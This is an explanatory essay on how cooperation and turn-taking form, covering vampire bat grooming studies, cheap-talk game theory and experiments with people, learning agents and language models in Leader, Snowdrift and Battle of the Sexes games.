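*Reciprocity* recounts that early field studies of vampire bats found a correlation between help given and help received, the same kind of evidence as the game provides. Researchers have since looked more closely at how costly help begins by introducing bats that had never met and watching their relationships form.

Unrelated female vampire bats typically "test the waters" by huddling together, then grooming each other and only later sharing food, though most pairs don't reach the last stage, according to Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024) in *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted*. When researchers house unfamiliar bats together, most pairs begin grooming but only a few begin sharing food, according to Vrtilek, Smith-Vidaurre and colleagues (2025) in *Vocal convergence during formation of social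 relationships in vampire bats*. Grooming therefore seems to be a common early step that doesn't reliably lead to costly help.

*Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats* (Razik, Brown and Carter, 2022) describes an experiment with the random assignment that the game studies lack. The researchers put 21 female bats from three distant sites into a large cage for six weeks, confined them for one week in random groups of three, with one bat from each site, and then returned them to the large cage for nine more weeks. Afterwards, grooming had increased more between bats that had been confined together than between other pairs from different sites. Because the groups were random, the week together must have caused the difference. The experiment didn't measure food sharing, so it shows that repeated contact increases grooming, but not that grooming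 causes food sharing.

First encounters were weak predictors of later cooperation. In one of Carter and colleagues' two studies, neither friendly nor aggressive behaviour in the first six hours clearly predicted grooming or food sharing over the next ten months. In the other, the time strangers spent close together on the first day explained at most 3 percent of the variation in later grooming. If people are similar, a newcomer's first messages may matter less than the contact that follows.

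Grooming also takes much more time as a first step than sending a short message. Vampire bats spend about 1.5 to 6.3 percent of their time grooming others, according to *Social Grooming in Bats*, so time spent on one partner leaves less for the rest. A Girl Friend BETA player could send the same greeting to the whole group in seconds. The bat findings therefore support starting with a small investment, but they provide little evidence that one requiring almost no effort would work.

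Small first steps may not always be necessary either. Leimar and Bshary (2024), in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, simulated the evolution of food sharing in animals much like vampire bats. The simulated animals evolved to give new group members close to the maximum help from the start, although they could have evolved to give only a little at first. The newcomers were permanent members, so they had plenty of time to return the help. Group size mattered more, since helping almost disappeared when 24 animals formed a single group but survived when they divided into subgroups of about four.

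People sometimes build up cooperation gradually. In the experiment reported in *The development of cooperative relationships*, participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift. The first gifts were small but cost the giver real money. Participants gave more over successive rounds and tended to match changes in what their partner gave.

A small first step reveals less about a person when little money is at stake. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* reports how the same people acted in one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with different amounts at stake. Those who had fully cooperated with 1,000 yen at stake cooperated 90 percent of the time at a low stake, but those who had not cooperated at all still did so 71.5 percent of the time. At a high stake, the figures were 82.5 and 24.5 percent. Cooperation therefore distinguished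 the two groups much better at the high stake than at the low one.

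## What can costless messages achieve when interests partly conflict?

The short messages in Girl Friend BETA come close to what economists call cheap talk, which are messages that neither commit anyone to a move nor change the payoffs. A self-interested listener can still have reason to believe such a message, because the listener's response affects both players' payoffs and a speaker who would suffer if the listener were misled has a reason to tell the truth. In the Leader game, messages can help a good deal to keep the players from choosing the same move, but they help much less to decide who gets the better role.

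### When a listener has reason to believe

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a company that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be bored in a job that was too easy and overwhelmed in one that was too hard, she can state her ability and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even when hers is low, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

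Between these extremes, a message can be truthful if it is vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed this in a model where the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company matches the job's demands to the ability it expects, and Sally wants demands 0.1 above her true ability. She can't credibly state an exact figure, because she would always add a little, but she can credibly say whether her ability is below or above 0.3. The company then expects 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants demands of 0.4, halfway between those figures, so she has no preference. Below 0.3 she prefers the lower figure, and above it the higher one. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even this two-way message would not be credible.

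Crawford (1998) summarises the general result in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more a message can convey, and if their preferences are directly opposed, it can convey nothing.

Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which messages are ignored, called a babbling equilibrium. The speaker may as well send noise if the listener isn't paying attention, and the listener has no reason to pay attention to noise. Game theory alone therefore can't predict that talk will matter. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. They think listeners start from the normal meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

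### Two tests of an announced move

A speaker can still change a move after announcing it, whereas Sally cannot change her ability. Farrell and Rabin call a message about a move *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. They call it *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose one agent in the chore, where T=5, S=3, R=1 and P=0, announces "I will take". If the other agent believes this, it will yield, since yielding gets it 3 and taking gets it 0. The speaker then gets 5 by taking and 1 by yielding, so it will do what it said. A speaker that secretly meant to yield would not want to be believed, because both agents would then yield and get 1 each, instead of 3 for the speaker and 5 for the other. "I will take" therefore passes both tests, and so does "I will yield".

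In Snowdrift, with T=5, R=3, S=1 and P=0, "I will take" is still self-committing, because a speaker who expects the other to yield prefers 5 to 3. But it is no longer self-signalling, because a player who means to yield also wants the other to believe it. That player gets 3 if the other yields and only 1 if the other takes, so it would rather hide its intention to yield.

A promise to yield in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not even self-committing. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the speaker does better by taking, whether or not the listener believes the promise. The speaker also wants the listener to yield whether the speaker itself plans to yield or take.

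| Game | Announcement | Self-committing | Self-signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | "I will take" | yes | yes |
| Leader | "I will yield" | yes | yes |
| Snowdrift | "I will take" | yes | no |
| Snowdrift | "I will yield" | yes | no |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | "I will take" | yes | no |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | "I will yield" | no | no |

A player who means to yield wants the other to take in Leader, where S is larger than R, but not in Snowdrift, where R is larger. So in the Snowdrift versions of the chore where turn-taking is best, a pair can't fully trust announcements about whose turn it is.

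Theorists disagree about how much the second test matters. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a message is not credible if the speaker would want the listener to believe it even when it was false. Farrell and Rabin see merit in this argument but suspect that such messages often work anyway.

### When both agents announce

If only one agent can speak, it says "I will take" and the other yields, so the speaker gets 5 and the other gets 3. If both can speak, both want to say this. Either announcement would be credible on its own, but together they don't settle who yields. Farrell and Rabin compare the result to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way.

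Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed this problem for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Entering corresponds to taking, and staying out to yielding. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that Farrell assumes a firm does better staying out when its rival enters than when neither enters. Normally a firm outside a market earns the same either way, but the assumption could hold if the two firms also compete elsewhere and entry raises the rival's costs there. The assumption puts S above R, which gives the game Leader's payoff order. Farrell's result depends on it, because if S equalled R, the mixed equilibrium would already be worth S and announcements would add nothing.

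In Farrell's model, both players announce a move at the same time. If the announcements differ, they do what they announced. If the announcements match, they ignore them and play the mixed equilibrium, which in the chore is worth 15/7, or about 2.14. Suppose the other agent announces "take" with probability *q*. Then:

- announcing "take" earns 5(1 − *q*) + (15/7)*q* on average;
- announcing "yield" earns 3*q* + (15/7)(1 − *q*) on average.

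These are equal when *q* = 10/13, or about 0.77. The announcements then differ 35.5 percent of the time. In the remaining 64.5 percent, the agents fall back on the mixed equilibrium and make different moves about 49 percent of the time. The announcements therefore raise the share of plays with different moves from 49 to 67 percent and the average payoff from 2.14 to 2.80.

Further rounds of messages help less and less. The agents act on the first pair of announcements that differ, and play the mixed equilibrium if every pair matches.

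| Announcement rounds | Chance of announcing "take" in the first | Roles differ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 49% | 2.14 |
| 1 | 77% | 67% | 2.80 |
| 2 | 92% | 72% | 2.98 |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | just under 3 |

If the average payoff is *g* short of 3, one more round of announcements reduces the shortfall to *g*²/(2 + 2*g*). With more rounds, the average approaches 3 but never reaches it. An agent that announces "yield" gets 3 if the other announces "take", and otherwise gets whatever the rest of the conversation is worth, which is less than 3. In equilibrium, announcing "take" can't be worth more than announcing "yield", so the average stays below 3. Extra rounds also reduce what an agent loses by insisting on the better role, so the agents insist more often and waste most of the time they are given.

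For other payoffs, each player's average approaches S as rounds of talk are added, while a pair that always splits the roles averages (T + S)/2. Even unlimited talk leaves each player (T − S)/2 short, which is one task in the chore. If T and S were equal, each round would halve the shortfall and the players would eventually lose nothing. Farrell is right that talk can't achieve complete coordination if there is even a small conflict, but the loss is small in that case.

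Farrell and Rabin also report Rabin's 1994 result that, given enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because they can always give up and say "You choose." In the chore, this minimum is also 3, so Farrell's equally placed agents get about the minimum.

Differences between the players can make talk more effective. In Farrell's model of market entry, firms can tell each other only what they intend to do. Park (2002), in *Cheap-Talk Coordination of Entry by Privately Informed Firms*, studied the same problem with firms that each know something the others don't. Talk could then lead them to an efficient outcome in every case, and speaking in turn allowed a greater variety of efficient outcomes than speaking at the same time.

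### Picking a leader by lot

Two agents that see the same coin toss can do better than they could with any number of announcements. If one takes on heads and the other takes on tails, each averages a payoff of 4. Neither has a reason to deviate after the toss, since both outcomes are equilibria of the single round.

The coin is an example of a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a random rule that recommends a move to each player, where each does best to follow its own recommendation as long as the other does the same. For one agent in the chore, let *a* be the probability that the rule has it take while the other yields, *b* the probability of the reverse, *c* the probability that both yield and *d* the probability that both take. The agent will follow the rule if:

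- 4*a* ≥ 3*d*, so that it takes when told to take;
- 3*b* ≥ 4*c*, so that it yields when told to yield.

The same must hold for the other agent with *a* and *b* swapped. The coin sets *a* and *b* to 1/2 and *c* and *d* to 0, which easily meets both conditions. The mixed equilibrium, with *a* and *b* at 12/49, *c* at 9/49 and *d* at 16/49, meets them with equality. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' random choices are independent.

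A public coin is enough in Leader, because no rule can give both agents more than 4. In Snowdrift, if each agent loses only half a task when both repair at once, so that R is 4.5, a coin still gives an average of 4. A trusted go-between could raise the average to about 4.38 by privately telling both agents to yield three times in four, and otherwise telling one at random to take and the other to yield. An agent told to yield would gain nothing by taking, but this works only if neither agent learns what the other was told.

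Agents without a shared coin to flip can use messages to pick a winner at random. Farrell and Rabin suggest that each player name "odd" or "even" at the same time, with one player getting their favourite outcome if the words match and the other if they don't. This assumes that the two have already agreed who wins on a match. Identical agents need a rule that treats them alike, such as rock-paper-scissors. Each picks one of the three words at random, the winner gets its favourite outcome, and a tie means another round. If one agent picks at random, every word gives the other the same chance of winning, so neither can gain by choosing differently. A rule that the higher number wins would fail, because both agents would name the highest number allowed.

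One round of exchanging these words gives an average payoff of 3.38, even if the agents fall back on the mixed equilibrium after a tie. That is more than unlimited announcements can achieve. Three rounds raise the average to 3.93, and with more rounds it approaches 4. The words work better than "I will take" because they have no meaning that would make either agent insist on one.

The method has practical weaknesses. An agent that sees the other's word before choosing always wins, and two copies of a program that draw the same random numbers tie forever. The loser could also announce "I will take" after the lottery, and that message would still pass both credibility tests. The lottery therefore works only if both agents treat the result as final. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would settle on a fair lottery in ordinary conversation, and expect each player to argue for the outcome they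 prefer. They add that a rigid social convention may serve the players better than talk when nobody controls the conversation.

Letting only one agent, chosen at random, send a message has the same effect as flipping a coin. This would be easy to arrange for two programs that share a channel.

### What people do with messages

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had people play the game once with each partner, either without messages or after one or both players announced a move. When both did, they made their announcements at the same time, either once or three times. Crawford's survey gives the results from this and two later studies by the same group, with Stag Hunt for comparison. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but one who hunts stag alone catches nothing.

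| Pairs that coordinated | No messages | One speaker | Both speak once | Both speak three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 41% | 95% | 55% | 63% |
| Stag Hunt (both hunt stag) | almost none | 53% | 90% | – |

When only one player could send messages, Battle of the Sexes pairs nearly always reached that player's favourite outcome. When both could, coordination improved only slightly and extra rounds of messages added little, as in Farrell's model. Crawford considers the results very close to the model's predictions. Farrell and Rabin caution that many players in the 1989 experiment announced moves that were neither self-committing nor self-signalling, apparently hoping for an attractive outcome that was not an equilibrium. Players who understood the game might therefore coordinate somewhat more than 55 percent of the time with two-way talk.

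Messages from both players help in Stag Hunt, where the players need to make the same move and mainly want reassurance, but a second speaker makes coordination harder in Leader, where they need to make different moves. A designer who adds a two-way channel to Leader because it improved cooperation in a game like Stag Hunt could be disappointed.

Stag Hunt also provides evidence on the second credibility test. Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose experiments Crawford describes, compared two versions of the game. In one, players who meant to hunt alone still strictly preferred their partner to hunt stag. Players announced "stag" just as often in this version as in the other, but their partners believed them far less. People therefore seem to notice when a speaker would gain from a false message, though the messages still had some use.

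A suggestion from outside can replace conversation if it seems fair. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio that Crawford also reports, players could not talk but saw a public, non-binding suggestion. When it named one of three equally good equilibria that favoured neither player, 98 percent coordinated on it, against 40 percent without a suggestion. Only 16 percent followed suggestions that favoured one player. A suggestion in Leader always favours someone in the current round, so showing both players the coin toss or rota behind it would probably help.

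Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared messages with evidence of past behaviour. In each session, 20 participants played ten rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken (another name for Snowdrift), with a new partner every round. In some sessions, players had no information about their partner. In others, one player in each pair saw either a message about the partner's intended move or the move the partner had made against somebody else in the previous round.

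Chicken paid T=80, R=70, S=50 and P=40. Both players yielding was therefore worth more in total than one taking and one yielding.

| Chicken | Moves that were "yield" | Roles differed | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 54% | 48% | 60.9 |
| Message | 56% | 53% | 62.2 |
| Partner's last move | 63% | 44% | 63.4 |

Messages made players more likely to take different roles, while seeing past moves made them more likely to yield. Players who saw past moves earned slightly more, but that advantage depends on a high R, the payoff when both players yield. In Leader, the extra yielding would have led to more matching moves and lower payoffs.

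Chicken players often bluffed, as the second test predicts. Of those who announced that they would take, 57 percent then yielded. Listeners seem to have expected this, since 70 percent of them took after hearing such an announcement. But given how senders behaved, taking was worth only about one point more to these listeners than yielding, so they had little reason to judge messages carefully.

Overall, messages in Chicken matched the sender's move 54 percent of the time, while the sender's previous move matched it 67 percent of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 63 and 72 percent. In Stag Hunt, messages were the better guide, at 89 percent against 80. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that words are more useful than past actions when the game makes the words credible. They did not test Leader, but both of its announcements pass both tests, so a single speaker's message should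 be a good guide there too. The 95 percent in Battle of the Sexes supports this expectation.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results fit the theory less well. Players kept about half of their promises to yield, although they always earned more by breaking them. Yielding rose from 22 percent without information to 40 percent with messages. Song, Shen and Han (2025) note in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* that this effect tends to fade among strangers and to last when the same people keep playing together.

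They also simulated populations in which players can signal that they will yield before they play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When anyone could meet anyone, takers won unless payoffs had little influence on which strategies spread. Yielding survived when players met only their neighbours on a grid. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, expanded the model from four strategies to all eight that its rules allow and again found that signals alone did little when anyone could meet anyone. These players have no memory of each other, so they cannot earn trust. Yielding survives on the grid because yielders form clusters.

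### What repetition adds

Repetition makes it easier to agree on who goes first, because the loser's turn comes next. In the chore with a discount factor of 0.9, two agents that follow Lau and Mui's rule of randomising and then alternating average 3.68 tasks per round. If the agents add one of Farrell's announcement rounds before their first move, each announces "take" with probability 0.58 instead of 0.77, and the average rises to 3.84. With more rounds of talk, the average approaches 3.95, the payoff for going second. Tossing a coin to decide who goes first gives 4. Announcements can therefore get much closer to the best possible result than they can in a single play.

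Messages can also repair mistakes. After a clash, a message such as "I'll yield next" passes both tests and can restore the alternation at once, whereas agents following Lau and Mui's rule have to randomise again. With one wrong move in a hundred, this would raise the average from about 3.87 to 3.93, matching a fixed schedule without requiring the agents to keep a common count of the rounds.

Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, tested free conversation between partners who played 30 rounds together. Each condition had 16 pairs, and a pair counted as taking turns if it swapped roles at least four times in a row.

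| T, S, R, P | Took turns without chat | Took turns with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0, 0 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 20, 10, 0, 11 | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| 29, 1, 0, 11 | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The top row shows the payoffs of Battle of the Sexes, the closest of these games to Leader. In one pair playing it, a player announced in the chat that they would take no matter what, and did so for some time before relenting. Conversation had a much larger effect here than two-way announcements had in Cooper and colleagues' one-shot games, probably because players could propose a whole schedule of turns and the one who yielded first soon got a turn.

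In the lower two games, P exceeds S, so a player gains immediately by taking out of turn. Players who could chat typically described their lapses as mistakes. Sibly and colleagues find this plausible in the top game, where a lapse lowers both players' payoffs, but most lapses in the lower two benefited the player who made them. An apology is easier to believe in Leader, because an agent that takes out of turn loses 3 tasks.

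Chat had little effect on players cooperating only for gain. In a further experiment, 32 participants in each condition played the bottom game for 14 rounds with each of five partners. Six participants without chat never joined in turn-taking, while everyone with chat did. But the number who took turns strategically and avoided yielding at the end hardly changed, from seven without chat to five with it. In Leader, players have no such temptation in the last round.

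Promises about later rounds are harder to judge than announcements about the current one. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output to raise prices. If each would respond to cheating by permanently returning to full output, both may do best to keep the agreement. But a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to accept, so the proposal is not self-signalling.

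"I'll take now and you can take next time" has a similar weakness in Leader. An agent that wants the better role permanently could say this to make its partner yield today, then announce "I will take" again tomorrow. Tomorrow's message would be credible, and the partner would do best to yield again. The two tests can't distinguish this agent from one that means to share, but an agent's record can, because one that has yielded when its turn to yield came has already passed up chances to insist. Players in the online game also seem to have responded more to newcomers' help than to their messages.

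In a later experiment, reported in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed players both a message and the sender's previous move. In one condition, players also saw whether the sender had lied to their last partner. Players did better when these signals pointed to the same move and worse when they conflicted.

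## Do AI agents take turns when they cannot communicate?

AI agents that cannot exchange messages can break the symmetry between them only through their moves, and in experiments so far they have done this unreliably. Simple learning programs tend to clash or let one agent dominate. GPT-4 kept pursuing its preferred outcome even when it could predict that its partner was about to do the same. Two models from 2026 did much better in a one-round test, but player numbers that distinguished the copies probably helped.

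### Learning by trial and error

Suppose two programs learn the chore from the earlier sections, with T=5, S=3, R=1 and P=0, by trial and error. Neither remembers past rounds. Each takes more often when taking has earned more than yielding. If the other program takes with probability *p*, taking earns 4 − 7*p* more than yielding on average. Suppose by chance A takes in 60 percent of rounds and B in 50 percent. Taking then earns A 0.5 tasks more than yielding, so A takes more often, while it earns B 0.2 tasks less, so B takes less often. The gap widens until A always takes and B always yields.

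Learners of this kind therefore drift from the mixed equilibrium into dominance, as most of Arifovic and Ledyard's simulated pairs with one-move plans did. To take turns, an agent needs to remember who last took the better role and learn that yielding now leads to that role later.

Q-learning, a standard method in AI, can in principle learn to take turns. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring in each situation. It corrects these estimates as it plays and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. It also makes some moves at random to discover alternatives, but does so less often as training goes on.

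In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained groups of two to ten such agents on the Honey-Jar Game, in which bear cubs share one jar of honey. Each cub starts two steps from the jar and can see where the others are. At every step it either moves forward (taking) or stays where it is (yielding). A cub that reaches the jar alone gets 100 points. If all the cubs arrive together, the opening jams and nobody gets anything. If some but not all arrive together, each of them gets a small share. The cubs then return to their starting positions for the next episode.

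The best pattern for the group is what Papadopoulos and colleagues call *perfect alternation*, in which each of the *n* agents wins alone exactly once in any *n* consecutive episodes. Three agents could do this by winning in the order A, B, C, A, B, C and so on.

### Why average payoffs hide the failure

Ordinary fairness measures compare the agents' totals, so they don't capture the order in which the agents won. The table shows four ways two agents could share eight episodes.

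| Winners | Average points (A, B) | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 50, 50 | 1.00 |
| A B B A B A A B | 50, 50 | 0.79 |
| A A A A B B B B | 50, 50 | 0.36 |
| A A A A A A A A | 100, 0 | 0.25 |

The score is the main one of six that Papadopoulos and colleagues propose. For two agents, it is the average value of all pairs of consecutive episodes. A pair counts as 1 if different agents win, 1/4 if the same agent wins both, 2/9 if one episode is a tie and 0 if both are ties.

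The agents in the top three rows have equal totals, although in the third row B waits four episodes for its first win. The second row is the beginning of the Thue–Morse sequence, which divides discounted payoffs more evenly than strict alternation does but gets a lower score. The measure therefore reflects regularity, and a group can score below 1 without being unfair.

The learners did worse on this score than agents that moved at random. These are the results for learners that could remember who won the last episode:

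| Agents | Q-learning | Random moves | Perfectly alternating agents that would give the learners' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.2 |

The last column gives the score in more familiar terms. Ten learners coordinated about as well as a group in which about two agents took turns and the other eight never won.

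Ordinary fairness, the ratio of the lowest total to the highest, was often above 0.9, and for five learners it was 0.96. Random players also look fair by this standard, because luck evens out over thousands of episodes. The ratio also leaves out any agent that has earned nothing, so shutting one agent out completely doesn't lower it.

Efficiency, the share of the possible reward that a group collects, showed more clearly than fairness that something was wrong, though it could not show whether the agents were taking turns. The highest efficiency that Papadopoulos and colleagues mention for their learners is 0.68, while random players reached 0.82 in pairs and at least 0.74 in groups of three.

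Alternation rose early in training, when the agents still made many random moves that spread the wins around, and then fell as they settled into habits. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons why the agents failed to take turns. The reward for yielding arrives only in a later episode, so the agents struggle to connect it to the yielding. Each agent's partners also keep changing their behaviour while it learns, and all the agents stop exploring at the same time, which can lock them into bad habits. A more powerful version of the method, which replaces the table with a neural network, scored 0.13 with three agents, about the same as the ordinary version.

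Some of the learners knew only the agents' positions and not who had won last. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that these learners could also represent perfect alternation. This seems doubtful because every episode starts from the same positions, so an agent that always responds to the same positions in the same way would repeat its behavior each time. But memory made almost no difference in groups of up to five, so a lack of memory can't be the main problem.

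### How far this applies to Leader

In the two-agent Honey-Jar Game, an agent that yields gets nothing, the same as if both agents clash, so it has no immediate reason to yield when it expects its partner to take. In Leader, yielding to a partner that takes gives a better payoff than clashing. Learners should therefore find it easier to stop clashing in Leader, but they could easily do so by settling into dominance, where one agent always takes and the other always yields.

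*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of learners ended up with one agent monopolising the jar, which ordinary fairness measures can detect. The failure they miss appears with three or more agents. The paper also offers a measure that combines how regular each agent's waits are with how evenly the wins are spread. It ranks groups in nearly the same order as the alternation scores and takes between a twentieth and a sixth of their computing time.

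Results are more encouraging for Battle of the Exes, the game that Hawkins and Goldstone used with people, in which the yielder also earns something. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* describes turn-taking as a typical result of computer studies of this game. It also cites work by Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla in which Q-learning agents took turns more readily when they weighted losses more heavily than gains. The Honey-Jar results therefore show that independent learners can fail badly at turn-taking, but not that they would fail in Leader.

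### Learning about a partner who is also learning

Ordinary learners treat their partners as a fixed part of the environment. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). Before adjusting its strategy, a LOLA agent works out how the adjustment will affect what its partner learns next. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners usually learned to take in every round, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

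This foresight is less obviously helpful in Leader. A LOLA agent in the chore can work out that if it takes more often, an ordinary learner will learn to yield, which gives it an extra reason to take. Once the partner always yields, the LOLA agent gets 5 tasks per round instead of the 4 it would average by taking turns. Two LOLA agents that ignored past rounds would each try to push the other into yielding, so they would clash more often.

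Agents that remember the last round could learn to alternate instead, but the method itself does not favour alternation over dominance. An exploited partner can gain by taking too in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Leader, so success at shaping a partner's learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma is only weak evidence about Leader.

### GPT-4 and its favourite option

Language models don't need to learn a game from scratch, since their training text contains plenty of game theory and descriptions of people taking turns. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether five models could use this knowledge. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023 or earlier. In each round, a model received the rules and the history of the game and answered with a single letter.

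In the Battle of the Sexes game, the letters were F and J. If both players chose F, one got 10 points and the other 7. If both chose J, these payoffs were reversed, and if they chose different letters, neither got anything. Taking means choosing your preferred letter, so T=10, S=7, and R and P are both 0. This puts the game on the border between Leader and Hero.

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two letters, as people often do. The program began with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, so the two matched in only five. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35. If GPT-4 had followed the alternation, each would have earned 85.

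GPT-4 behaved the same way when the researchers changed the letters, the order of the options, the units of payment and the cover story. When they changed the payoffs, the only difference was which letter it kept choosing.

GPT-4 failed to take turns even though it could predict its partner's moves, because it didn't use those predictions when choosing its own. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round five on, and from round three when it only watched the game as an outsider. Selfishness doesn't explain the failure, since a selfish player who knows that its partner is about to take should yield and get 7 points instead of none.

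Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, and it began to alternate from round five. A player that chooses its favourite in the first four rounds and then joins the program's alternation earns 71 points, compared with 50 if it chooses its favourite in every round.

In an experiment with 195 participants, each person played ten rounds against either ordinary GPT-4 or GPT-4 with the added prediction step. In Battle of the Sexes, those who played against the version with the prediction step matched their partner more often and earned more. They were also more likely to believe they were playing with a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prediction step made mutual cooperation slightly more common but did not clearly change participants' scores.

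These results may not apply to newer models, because GPT-4 had to answer with one letter and could not reason first. The prediction step let it reason a little, but many later models reason at length before they answer. The experiment does show that a model can understand a partner's pattern and still not act on it, so a test that only asks models about turn-taking could overestimate how well they take turns.

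Akata and colleagues also had the models play 144 games with two players and two moves each. Rapoport's 78 games become 144 if games that differ only in which player has which role are counted separately, so Leader should be among them. But the results are grouped into six families, with no separate figure for Leader. The scoring also works against turn-taking, because it divides a player's points by the most that player could have earned if both players had tried to maximise that player's payoff. In Battle of the Sexes, a dominant player would score 1 and a player who took turns would score only 0.85. TMGBench, a benchmark from 2024, also covers all 144 games, but it tests how well models reason about them.

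### Matching moves without sharing the better role

Later studies of Battle of the Sexes include newer models, but they mostly measure whether players match, not whether they share the better role. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used the same payoffs as Akata and colleagues and again had pairs play ten rounds. The study tested four models in February 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each player had a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality and received instructions in one of five languages.

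All four models matched more often as the game went on, but they differed a lot:

| Model | First round | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | matched more than the others | almost always matched |
| GPT-4o | mostly mismatched | matched moderately often |
| Mistral Large | mostly mismatched | still mismatched fairly often |
| Llama 3.1 405B | mostly mismatched | largely uncoordinated |

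Coordination dropped sharply when players had selfish personalities, and players instructed in French coordinated more than those instructed in other languages. A few words in a prompt could therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet players matched almost perfectly, which could mean that they alternated, that one of them got its preferred option every time, or that both tended to choose the option listed first.

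*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In six coordination games, including two versions of Battle of the Sexes, every model coordinated in 62 to 85 percent of cases. Like the FAIRGAME results, these figures don't show who got the better role. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy, so their results can't show whether two such models would start taking turns with each other.

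The models differed far more in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5 Nano yielded in 1.5 percent of moves and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 percent. These rates are not fully comparable, because GPT-5 Nano also played against other models while Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies. Still, models that coordinated similarly well could differ greatly in how often they yielded, so a high rate of yielding in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor guide to coordination.

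In these games, Opus 4.6 almost always yielded in the first round. After that, it yielded 92.8 percent of the time if its partner had just yielded and 4.5 percent of the time if its partner had just taken, which is close to tit-for-tat. Two agents that brought exactly these habits to the chore would switch in and out of alternation, like two tit-for-tat players who make mistakes, and would average only about 2 tasks per round over a long game. Opus 4.6 might well behave differently when it sees Leader's payoffs.

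### Can two copies of one model make different moves?

Many systems run several copies of the same model, and copies are the hardest case for symmetry breaking. Even when two copies randomise independently with the same probabilities, they make different moves at most half the time. Better reasoning can't raise this limit, because both copies reach the same conclusions.

How the options are named can greatly affect whether two copies of an agent coordinate, even when the game is the same. Suppose the agents in the chore are called Agent 1 and Agent 2, and each has to answer "Agent 1 repairs the file" or "Agent 2 repairs the file". If both copies prefer the first answer, they coordinate. But if the options are "take" and "yield", a shared preference for the first answer makes them clash. Naming the agents in the options helps only because the agents have different names and each knows its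 own.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play about 53,000 one-round games. Each copy was told that the other players were running the same model, but it couldn't send messages and had no history of earlier play. The two most advanced models were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, from May and July 2026. The other eleven were much smaller models that anyone can download. A score of 1 is the best combined result, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst combined result.

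Copies of the smaller models often did well when they needed to make the same move. They did much worse in "anti-coordination" games, where both players gain by choosing differently. Several models scored below −0.5, which means their copies kept making the same choice and would have done better by tossing coins. Results in Battle of the Sexes were mixed, and Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Larger models within this group were not reliably better than smaller ones.

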